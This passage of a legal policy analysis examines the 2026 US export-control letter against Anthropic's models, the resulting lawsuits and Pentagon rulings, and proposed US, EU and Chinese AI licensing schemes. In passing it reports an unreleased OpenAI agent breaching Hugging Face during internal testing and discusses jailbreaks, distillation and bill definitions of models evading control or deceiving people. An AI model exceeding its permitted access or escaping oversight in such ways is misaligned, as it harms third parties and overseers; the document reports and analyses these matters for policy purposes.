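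The government could reply that a Russian officer can pose as a customer in Toronto, so a rule limited to Russia would be easy to evade. This is a reasonable argument for restricting anonymous users, but a much weaker one for restricting a Canadian engineer at Anthropic, whose identity the company knows.

### Weights, answers and access

Export law normally covers things that cross a border, but it also has a rule for "deemed exports". If a company in California releases controlled technology to an Indian engineer in the next office, the law treats the release as an export to India. The rule does not apply to releases to US citizens or permanent residents.

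People who use a hosted model type a question and get an answer over the internet, while the model stays on the developer's computers. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the answers, and any use of the running model.

The weights fit export law best, since anyone who has them can run the model. But ordinary customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein points out that these employees could include the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. Even for the weights, the government needed to identify some other item, because the regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use one. Lutnick did not say what item the models were required for.

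Export controls may cover some of a model's answers. If a model explains to a foreign user how to build hacking software that is itself under export control, the explanation may count as controlled technology, and the user has clearly received it. Most answers, such as help with a lease, contain nothing like this. To ban every use because of a few dangerous answers, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not catch them, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

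The letter could reach ordinary customers in the United States only if using the model counts as a "release" of it. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that it does not. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one, because the technology stays hidden. The deemed-export rule covers source code, the version of a program that people can read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. Someone who uses a hosted model sees neither the code nor the weights.

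In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau also took the position that using software over the internet is not an export if the user gets no copy of the technology. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that the bureau still had them on its website in June 2026.

The government would probably answer that models can be distilled. A competitor can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, which transfers some of the first model's abilities without stealing its weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with an analogy to object code. A skilled programmer can laboriously work back from object code to the source code, but the regulations still do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Distillation would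 be a good reason to limit customers who send millions of questions, but it does not show that a paralegal who sends ten has received the technology.

### What a bill in Congress implies

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau control foreigners' remote access to export-controlled items. The bill had not become law when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown treat it as a sign that the bureau lacked this power, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to grant it.

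One chamber's vote in 2026 is modest evidence on its own, because it can't change what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has. The bureau's own opinions are more damaging. They consistently held that remote use is not an export, and even after *Loper Bright* a court may give weight to an agency's consistent view. Courts still sometimes defer to an agency's interpretation of its own regulations, but rarely when a new interpretation surprises people who relied on the old one.

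The bill also suggests that Congress could give the bureau control over the use of hosted models abroad with a few lines of legislation. Congress would still have to decide separately whether an American company needs permission to serve American customers, because no definition of "export" could include domestic service.

### Plausible or strained?

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", while the Harvard Law Review essay calls it novel and uncertain. Their views are still close, since both think a control on weights is easier to justify legally and doubt that using a hosted model is an export. They may differ partly because Rozenshtein wrote on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he could not yet know that Lutnick had relied on a regulation about military intelligence. He was also comparing the government's probable authority with its earlier attempt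 to blacklist Anthropic, which he thought legally dubious.

The letter imposed several license requirements, some with a stronger legal basis than others. The bureau had a respectable case for requiring a license before foreign employees could handle the weights. Its case for cutting off users abroad was weaker, and its case for cutting off foreigners in the United States who only typed questions was weaker still. The government could also have argued that export controls concern foreign affairs, where courts tend to defer more to presidents. The 2026 tariff decision left open how far that deference extends.

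Other routes would also have had problems. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, but they rest on IEEPA, which exempts informational materials, and a definition in one statute does not automatically carry over to another. Mayer Brown suggests a better option, in which the bureau could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control in a category it keeps for newly restricted items. Every developer would then know what the bureau considered dangerous. This would not settle whether remote use is an export, but it would at least treat similar models alike.

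### Was this licensing?

The Center for American Progress says of the government's control over releases, "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one." It counts the export letter, the request to OpenAI and the secret framework among the steps.

Officials describe something more limited, in line with the disclaimer in Trump's order. Kessler told the House committee that the letter to Anthropic was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, does that kind of work. He expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases and cited the June order as the framework for now.

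The two episodes were legally quite different. Anthropic faced a license requirement that may have been invalid, but it came from an agency with licensing powers and carried the usual penalties. No law forbade OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, and the approval that Axios reported in July lifted no prohibition. That approval meets almost no part of the stricter definition of a permit that Biber and Ruhl use.

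But OpenAI had seen the government switch off a competitor's best models two weeks earlier. When Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. Companies would find it hard to treat a request from such an official as optional. The charge of de facto licensing therefore seems right about how the system works, although half of the system is not legally licensing.

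There is a case for the government's action. The government believed that a widely available model could help people attack computer systems, Congress had given it no law for dealing with that risk, and the letter took effect within hours. The restrictions ended in less than a month. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

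The think tank's main objection is that nobody outside the government can check how it uses this power. The threshold for a covered model is classified and the framework is secret. The House members' questions show that in June the process also lacked, among other things, a published standard for lifting the restriction, a deadline for a decision and a named person responsible for making it. The think tank imagines an administration giving its own party early access to a new model before an election while keeping it from the opposition. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but under a secret process the opposition might have no way to find out.

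Unequal treatment is a more immediate worry. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department Anthropic was suing at the time, publicly celebrated the action against the company. None of this proves that the letter was a punishment, since a real jailbreak would have been a good reason to act against any developer, but a written standard would have made it much easier to tell.

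Members of both parties criticized the process. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should be examining the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

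Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay saying that the government should be able to block the deployment of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous. He also asked for protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. After the shutdown, the company repeated that it supported such a power if a statute established it with a fair and transparent process, and said the letter did not meet that standard.

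### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23, Legion sued the government in federal court in Washington. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential," arguing that a company that loses a few weeks in AI may never catch up.

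Legion argued that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials that IEEPA protects. It asked the judge to cancel the directive and planned to ask for an order suspending it in the meantime.

The government rescinded the directive before any judge ruled on it, and Legion dropped the case in early July. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, links the dismissal to the return of international access in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. So no court has decided whether an AI model is controlled technology, whether using a hosted model is an export, or whether section 4817 allowed the department to skip public notice.

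Legion might have had trouble winning even with the better reading of the law. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. A plaintiff can still raise constitutional claims or argue that the agency acted wholly outside its powers. But in the 2025 nuclear waste case, the Supreme Court said the second argument is very narrow and applies when an agency goes entirely beyond its authority and violates a specific prohibition in a statute. A debatable interpretation of "release" by the department might not meet that standard.

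Short restrictions are also hard to test in court. A judge usually needs months to decide a case like this, and the directive lasted about three weeks. US courts sometimes hear a dispute that has already ended if it is likely to happen again to the same plaintiff and would always end before a court could rule, but Legion did not ask for that. A developer has even less reason to sue than Legion, since it will need the government's goodwill for its next model. When reporters asked Anthropic about Legion's case, it pointed to a statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership".

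### Two rulings on the Pentagon's ban

Courts did rule in 2026 on another dispute between Anthropic and the government. It concerned federal purchasing rather than public releases, but the rulings offer substantial guidance on how officials must act when they restrict an AI company.

In February the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On February 27, in a social media post, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. About an hour later Defense Secretary Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued in California and Washington, D.C.

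Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic in the California case on August 27. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for publicly criticizing them. She also made several findings about power and procedure.

Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported the ban on commercial activity in Hegseth's post and argued that he could not have meant it literally. Lin held that the post was still a final agency action, which a court can review, because it was unqualified and took effect immediately. She reasoned that an agency could otherwise escape review by ignoring the procedures it was supposed to follow. By that reasoning, a firm order to a developer about an AI release would probably be reviewable wherever the Administrative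 Procedure Act applies, even if it came by email or in a post. A polite request with no stated consequence, like the one OpenAI described, would be much harder to challenge.

The formal designation failed too. The statute Hegseth used required him to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and to explain this to Congress. Lin found that he had offered only boilerplate. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, but Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it instead. The whole rationale was Michael's four-page memo, which he dated one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

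Lin also held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the ban, because the government had shown no emergency. The memo cited the risk that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin reasoned that Anthropic, if asked, could have explained that it had no access to models once the department had installed them.

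Nine agencies had violated section 558(b) of the Administrative Procedure Act, the same provision that stops an agency from creating a license requirement on its own authority. Anthropic could not have used section 558(b) against the export letter, because the exemption for export controls also covers that section.

The company lost its broadest claim, that the president had no power to order agencies to stop using its products. Lin found that the company had cited too little law to prove this, and added that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Her ruling therefore leaves the limits of presidential power over AI companies largely unchanged. She canceled the designation and approved a permanent injunction, but the department could still choose another supplier by lawful means.

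On September 25 the D.C. Circuit reached nearly the opposite result. Two of the three judges upheld a second designation that the department had made under a different statute, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

| Issue | California court, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | an "adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | sabotage or "subvert" a system | sabotage or "manipulate" a product |
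| Is a hostile motive necessary? | yes | no |
| When must the company get a hearing? | before the ban | afterwards is enough if speed matters |
| Why did the department act? | to punish public criticism | because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two statutes. Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, thought that training a model to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it, whatever the developer's reasons. He accepted that the California court had reasonably found no hostile motive, but motive mattered only under the other statute. The courts disagreed on the remaining two points. Lin had found retaliation, but Katsas saw a contract dispute. He also found that the department had acted properly by promptly telling Anthropic its reasons and letting it contest them afterwards.

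Judge Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her view that Congress wanted to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Her reading better fits the statute's neighboring words, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". The majority's reading has awkward results. National Law Review points out that under it, any software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could count as a supply chain risk.

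On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). For now, the ban on Claude in defense work is void under one statute but stands under the other, so *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (National Law Review) advises contractors to keep complying with it.

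The disagreement about hearings could matter most if the Commerce Department sends another letter like the one of June 12. A developer would cite Lin and say that it should have seen the evidence before it had to shut anything off. The government would cite Katsas and say that it can't delay action on a dangerous model. Its claim to urgency would be stronger than the Pentagon's was in a dispute over contract terms. The government might also say that Anthropic got a warning in June, if Sacks is right that officials first asked the company to fix the problem itself.

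## What do AI laws and bills decide themselves, and what do they leave to an agency?

A statute could have settled much of what people argued about after the June letter, including who may hold back a model, on what grounds and for how long. Four bills in Congress would settle some of these questions, but they differ considerably in what they leave to officials.

The most drastic bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban the most powerful AI and require a new department's approval for the tier below. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would require developers to join a Department of Energy testing program. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would have the Commerce Department license companies that audit AI developers, and would let the Commerce secretary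 suspend work on a dangerous model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident.

None of these bills is law. Hawley's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no later action. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and Representative Ted Lieu introduced the Kill Switch Act the same day. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on September 23, and it was still in committee when Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* described it. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

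The FRONTIER Act will probably come back in a different form. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would let states keep stricter AI laws and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The comparison here uses the July text.

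| Bill | What it forbids | Who can change the threshold | Standard for approving a model | Who ends a ban or pause | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | superintelligence; advanced AI without a charter | the new department | rules the department will write | Congress for the ban, the department for the pause | sponsors' summary names no special route |
| Risk Evaluation Act | release without joining the testing program | Congress | none | program expires after seven years unless Congress renews it | no special route |
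| FRONTIER Act | defying a suspension order | Commerce, upward only | none, but auditors need a license | orders lapse after 45 or 90 days | agency hearing, then a federal court in Washington |
| AI Kill Switch Act | running a large AI service without a way to shut it down | Homeland Security, every year | none | Homeland Security | reconsideration, then the D.C. Circuit |

### What each bill forbids

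The Sanders and Casar ban depends on the definition of superintelligence, which its sponsors changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early September, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By September 23 they had narrowed this to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to the announcement reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity. The narrowing was wise, because frontier models already match people at a broad range of tasks, and the first wording might have banned products already on sale.

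It is less clear what happens to a system that falls short of superintelligence but shows signs of it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. But Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. A flat ban on the capacity to deceive would cover nearly the whole industry, because almost any good chatbot can deceive somebody if a user tells it to. The sponsors' summary suggests a milder rule, under which the department supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities.

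For systems it does not ban, the bill would require one license for training and another for release. Roll Call reports that companies would submit plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before deploying it.

Hawley's bill forbids only deployment, which it defines as giving anyone outside the developer's custody access to the system, including by publishing it as open source. A developer may deploy if it takes part in the Energy Department's program and hands over what the department requests, which can include code, training data and weights. The fine for breaking the rule is at least $1 million a day.

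The other two bills let developers train and release models without anyone's permission. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks by the time they deploy it. The Kill Switch Act requires them to maintain the technical means to cut off users or turn off a model.

The bills would have applied differently to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July, which involved an unreleased model in an internal test. The Sanders and Casar bill would have applied because developing the model would have needed permission. Hawley's ban on deployment would not have applied, although the Energy Department could have demanded information about the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could have restricted the model's internal use if the danger was great enough. It is less clear whether the Kill Switch Act would have applied, because it exempts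 incidents during "structured testing" and covers companies that make the technology available to others, which OpenAI had not yet done with this model. The government could argue that an agent attacking another company's computers has left the test, but Congress shouldn't rely on that argument to cover the most realistic case.

### Who sets the threshold

All four bills use computing power to decide which models or companies they cover. According to Stan, the Sanders and Casar bill defines advanced AI as a system trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Wilkins reports that the secretary of the new department could adjust the threshold as the technology advances, so it seems Congress would set the first threshold and the department would set later ones.

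Hawley's bill sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times higher, and the Energy Secretary can change the definition only with Congress's approval. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold, and the Under Secretary of Commerce who would run the system may raise it but not lower it.

This one-way power is a mistake because developers keep needing less computing for the same abilities. If the amount halves each year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> in three years, far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold but still above the Sanders and Casar one. The FRONTIER Act also requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower the threshold. The bill handles evasion better. It counts later fine-tuning together with the original training run, so a developer can't avoid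 the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

The FRONTIER Act also sets financial thresholds, requiring only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed auditor. A start-up with an unusually dangerous model would not have to hire one, though the secretary could still suspend its work.

The Kill Switch Act covers systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at market prices. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the price halves, the number of operations needed to reach the threshold doubles without a vote. This may be one reason the bill requires the Homeland Security Secretary to update the definitions every year. The bill applies only to companies that earn at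 least $500 million a year from such systems, and the secretary can revise that definition too.

### How safe a model has to be

The superintelligence ban would leave the question that matters most to an applicant, what a model must do to pass review, largely to the department. The ban's sponsors promise "clear rules and model review processes to ensure safe and secure development", but their summary does not indicate whether a model with uncertain risks should pass or fail.

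Hawley's bill avoids the question by setting no pass mark. The Energy Department would test models and give each developer a formal report, but a developer that cooperated fully could deploy a model even if its report was terrible. Under Biber and Ruhl's stricter definition of a permit, this isn't a license, because no official has discretion to refuse. But the bill does not define "participate" in the program, so the department might argue that a developer has not participated until testing is finished. Since the bill sets no deadline for testing, a slow department could then hold a model back indefinitely.

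Hawley's program prepares for a later law. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary must recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any licensing requirements the test results support. The secretary must also develop oversight options, including "potential nationalization". Congress would then decide with evidence it does not have now, although the industry can change a lot in 360 days.

The FRONTIER Act defines a safety standard for auditors to apply. They must assess whether a developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. To count as catastrophic under the bill, a risk must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The risk must also involve help with certain weapons, autonomous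 crimes or attacks, or a model evading control.

This standard is lenient. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 5% chance of contributing to a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the model passes easily. By contrast, a nuclear reactor must provide adequate protection to the public, however valuable its electricity is. The definition also doesn't distinguish between the people who get the benefits and the people who bear the risk. Congress may still want this standard, but it should understand what risks the standard allows.

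Developers would choose and hire their own auditors, so the auditor's license matters a great deal. The Under Secretary must find that an applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. An auditor loses its license if models it verified turn out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The bill also gives licensed auditors, but not developers, immunity from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, with an exception for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

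An auditor has no power to block a model. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary decides. The bill thereby complies with the rule that private companies may advise regulators but may not regulate their own rivals or clients.

### Who can lift a ban or a pause

Press accounts of the Sanders and Casar bill differ on who would end the pause on advanced AI. MeriTalk reported that the pause would last until Congress establishes federal safety rules. An AP story in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the new department would set those rules.

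AP correctly describes how the pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would end. Stan, who links to the bill text and draws on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, reports that the pause would start at once and end when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Sanders and Casar give much the same conditions. The pause would then end without another vote in Congress. MeriTalk was describing the plan announced on September 3, before the bill was introduced, but even then *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, referred to rules from "a federal regulator".

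Congress would still have some influence over the date, because the pause would last until the department is fully staffed. The Senate would have to confirm the department's secretary, and both houses would have to fund its staff, so either chamber could prolong the pause by doing nothing. A president could also prolong it by leaving posts empty, or end it early by filling them quickly and issuing minimal rules.

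The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, so only another statute could repeal it. But the department would have some control over its reach, because someone has to decide whether a particular system exceeds human performance in most domains. If the department never found that a system did, the ban would have no effect.

The FRONTIER Act has the most careful rules for ending a restriction. The Commerce Secretary can issue a provisional order, lasting at most 45 days, on a preliminary judgment that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on current facts. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the danger has passed. The House members who questioned Lutnick in June had asked for criteria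 like these.

A shutdown order under the Kill Switch Act has no expiry date. The bill requires the order to be proportionate to the incident but does not require the secretary to reconsider it once the developer has fixed the problem.

### Getting into court

The Kill Switch Act gives a company 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, and in the meantime the shutdown continues unless a court suspends it. The secretary must report to Congress the reasons for the order, but the bill doesn't require the secretary to give the company written reasons. Since courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time, Congress should add that requirement.

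The FRONTIER Act gives a developer more process within the agency and less access to court at first. The developer can ask for a hearing within 10 days, see the information the secretary relied on, and get a decision within 30 days of its request. The secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The developer can then challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days.

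But under this bill, courts generally can't review a provisional order until the secretary issues a final one, so an order as short as the June restrictions on Anthropic could end without any judge reviewing it. The exception is for claims that the emergency section itself, or the secretary's position or authority, violates the Constitution. A developer that thinks officials are punishing it for criticizing them might have to wait, because it would be challenging how they used a valid power.

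The criminal penalties make this worse. Willfully violating any emergency order, including a provisional one, is punishable by up to 10 years in prison. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily ban new drugs, with criminal penalties. That law also barred ordinary court review of the temporary bans, but defendants could still challenge a ban when prosecuted. The FRONTIER Act appears to close off that defense as well. If a provisional order lapsed and no final order followed, a person could face prison for violating an order that no court had been able to review. Congress could fix this with one sentence that lets defendants contest the order or lets the district court hear urgent challenges from the first day.

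The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency section the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This seems aimed at actions like the June letter, but might not have stopped it. One of Lutnick's legal grounds was the risk that the models would reach foreign military-intelligence services, and the government could claim that this is separate from imminent catastrophic risk. To rule out that argument, the clause would have to name the export control law and specify how the two laws interact.

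### Europe fixes the duties and leaves out the license

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does not require a license for general-purpose models. A developer that meets its duties under the Act may put a model on the market without waiting for approval.

The European Parliament and the member states' governments wrote the EU AI Act's main duties themselves. The developer of a model with "systemic risk", roughly the EU's term for a frontier model with large-scale effects, must evaluate the model and conduct adversarial testing. It must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and may argue that its model is an exception.

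The Commission can raise or lower the threshold by a "delegated act", which takes effect unless Parliament or the governments object. It can also designate a smaller model that it considers equally powerful. Hawley's bill does not allow this flexibility, and the FRONTIER Act would not allow changes to the threshold in both directions.

The EU treaties let legislators delegate only the "non-essential elements" of a law and require them to define the delegation's objectives, content, scope and duration. This principle resembles Germany's essentiality doctrine, but it covers policy choices generally as well as effects on basic rights. A number that identifies which models face the Act's stricter duties can count as a technical detail as long as it fits the purpose the legislature chose, but the Commission would need a new law to turn those duties into a license requirement.

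For the same reason, the Commission can't add to the Act's short list of banned practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It must review the list every year and report to the legislature, which decides whether to change it. Sanders and Casar would likewise set their ban by statute. But the EU's bans mostly describe what people do with a system, which is easier to judge than whether the system is smarter than people.

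Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can test a model, require its developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can challenge its decisions in the EU courts. The power to recall a model after release gives the Commission some of the control that a licensing agency has, but the Commission needs a reason to act, whereas a licensing agency can block a developer by leaving its application unanswered.

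### China's filing requirement

China's Administrative Licensing Law, in force since 2004, restricts who can create a license. The national legislature can create one by law. If it has not, the State Council, China's cabinet, can do so by regulation or, where necessary, by decision. Local legislatures and provincial governments have narrower powers. Ministries can't create licenses or add conditions to existing ones, but their rules may fill in the details of a license that a higher law created.

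In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other central bodies issued interim measures on generative AI, which rank as ministry rules. Under the measures, a service offered to the public that could shape opinion or mobilize people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. China's earlier rules on algorithms let companies file up to ten working days after launch. But for generative AI, the regulator also runs a separate filing process that companies must complete before they open a service to the public.

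A company submits its security assessment along with material such as lists of blocked keywords and test questions. A provincial office examines the application, and then the national regulator reviews it. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process. The measures exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China, so they control the release of models but not their training.

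Scholars of Chinese administrative law disagree about whether this filing is a license in fact. Those who say it isn't point out that "filing" normally means giving the government information for its records, and that the interim measures mention licenses separately, in a clause under which providers must obtain any license that laws or State Council regulations require. In their view, the regulator is collecting information and checking compliance with duties that already exist under laws on cybersecurity and data.

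Scholars on the other side argue that the generative AI filing is in effect a license, because a company can't lawfully launch without it, and officials examine the substance of the application and can send it back or leave it pending. A State Council regulation on the business environment, in force since 2020, forbids officials to create licenses in disguise by calling them filings or registrations. If the filing is a license, the ministries that created it probably had no power to do so.

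The second view describes the practice better. It also meets most of Biber and Ruhl's test, since officials exercise discretion and do more than fail to object. The cybersecurity laws are usually cited as the missing authority. They give officials broad duties to supervise security, but those duties don't clearly include a power to keep every new service off the market until officials are satisfied. A US court would recognize this problem from the eviction and vaccine cases.

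The label affects applicants' protections. Under the licensing law, an agency normally has 20 working days to decide, with a possible extension of 10, and must give any refusal in writing, with reasons and notice of the right to appeal. A company stuck in a filing process can't count on those protections. OpenAI was in a similar position when it held back GPT-5.6, because it had no license application on which to demand a decision.

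### Would US courts accept the delegations?

Among the four US bills, the Sanders and Casar bill and the Kill Switch Act leave officials the most discretion, because both let an agency redefine which systems the law covers. Each bill expressly grants its main power for AI, so neither has the defect that would probably invalidate a permit rule under the Defense Production Act. It is harder to say how far an agency could extend that power and whether Congress has given enough guidance for using it.

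The weakest clause in the superintelligence bill is probably the one that lets the secretary define advanced AI. If the secretary lowered the threshold so far that ordinary software companies needed charters, those companies would argue, as in the greenhouse gas permit case, that an agency can't bring an industry under its authority by replacing a number Congress wrote. A court might well agree that Congress meant only for the department to keep up with the technology. The nondelegation argument is weaker because the Supreme Court has accepted vaguer purposes than preventing AI from escaping human control. But the Court expects more guidance from Congress for broader powers, and this one would affect the whole economy.

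The secretary's definition would also help determine who goes to prison, since violations can bring up to 20 years. In *Touby*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether Congress must give more specific guidance when an agency's rule defines a crime, because the drug law was specific enough under either test. It required the attorney general to consider certain factors and to find an imminent hazard. If Congress let the secretary set the threshold without such guidance, a court would have a good opportunity to decide the question. Congress could avoid this by keeping the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold in the statute, letting the department move it only within a stated range, and requiring evidence for each change that models of that size can cause particular kinds of harm.

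The definition of superintelligence has a related problem, although Congress itself would write it. The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to tell people what it forbids. "Exceeds human cognitive performance" could refer to an average adult or to the best expert in each field, and a developer may not know which abilities a model will have until training is over. The simplest fix is to punish only those who continue after the department has identified a system as superintelligent, or who deliberately set out to build one. The department would need to publish a test, and developers would need a way to contest the result.

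The law should tie the end of the pause to a date. Congress may make a law's effect depend on executive action, as it did with the customs duties that the Supreme Court upheld in 1928. Courts can also order an agency to take a required action that it has unreasonably delayed, but a judge would struggle to decide when a department is fully staffed. A better clause would give the department, say, 18 months to issue rules on listed subjects, and would state whether the pause ends or continues if the department misses the deadline. Congress should make that choice because it determines who suffers from delay.

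The annual update of definitions is the weakest part of the Kill Switch Act. The secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, the national security importance of the companies' work, the technology's abilities, how developers make its weights available, and any other factor the secretary finds relevant. The bill lists these factors but never states what should make a system covered or exempt. A court could uphold the provision by reading "update" to allow only modest changes. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that an agency's power to "modify" a requirement allowed only moderate changes, and updating a definition sounds no broader than modifying one. Congress could do better by adding a principle, for example that the law should cover commercial systems capable of causing one of the incidents it lists.

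The bill defines those incidents itself, and the secretary can't change the definition, which makes the delegation much safer. Some of the incidents are concrete, such as unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. But "loss of control" includes a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by disobeying an instruction in a "high-stakes context", a term the bill doesn't define. A hospital's scheduling assistant that ignores an instruction might qualify. The requirement of a proportionate response should prevent a national shutdown over that, but requiring actual or likely serious harm would be a firmer limit.

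The FRONTIER Act delegates less, but one of its definitions also needs work. Its emergency power depends on an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending catastrophic risk. Because a risk is only a possibility of harm, a model that might someday help with a serious cyberattack arguably presents a catastrophic risk now. Read this way, "imminent" adds almost nothing, and the secretary could use emergency orders to control releases routinely, 90 days at a time. If Congress wants an emergency power, the bill should require that the harm itself be imminent and that the secretary find it likely to occur before ordinary oversight could prevent it.

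## Would a license requirement for AI models violate free speech?

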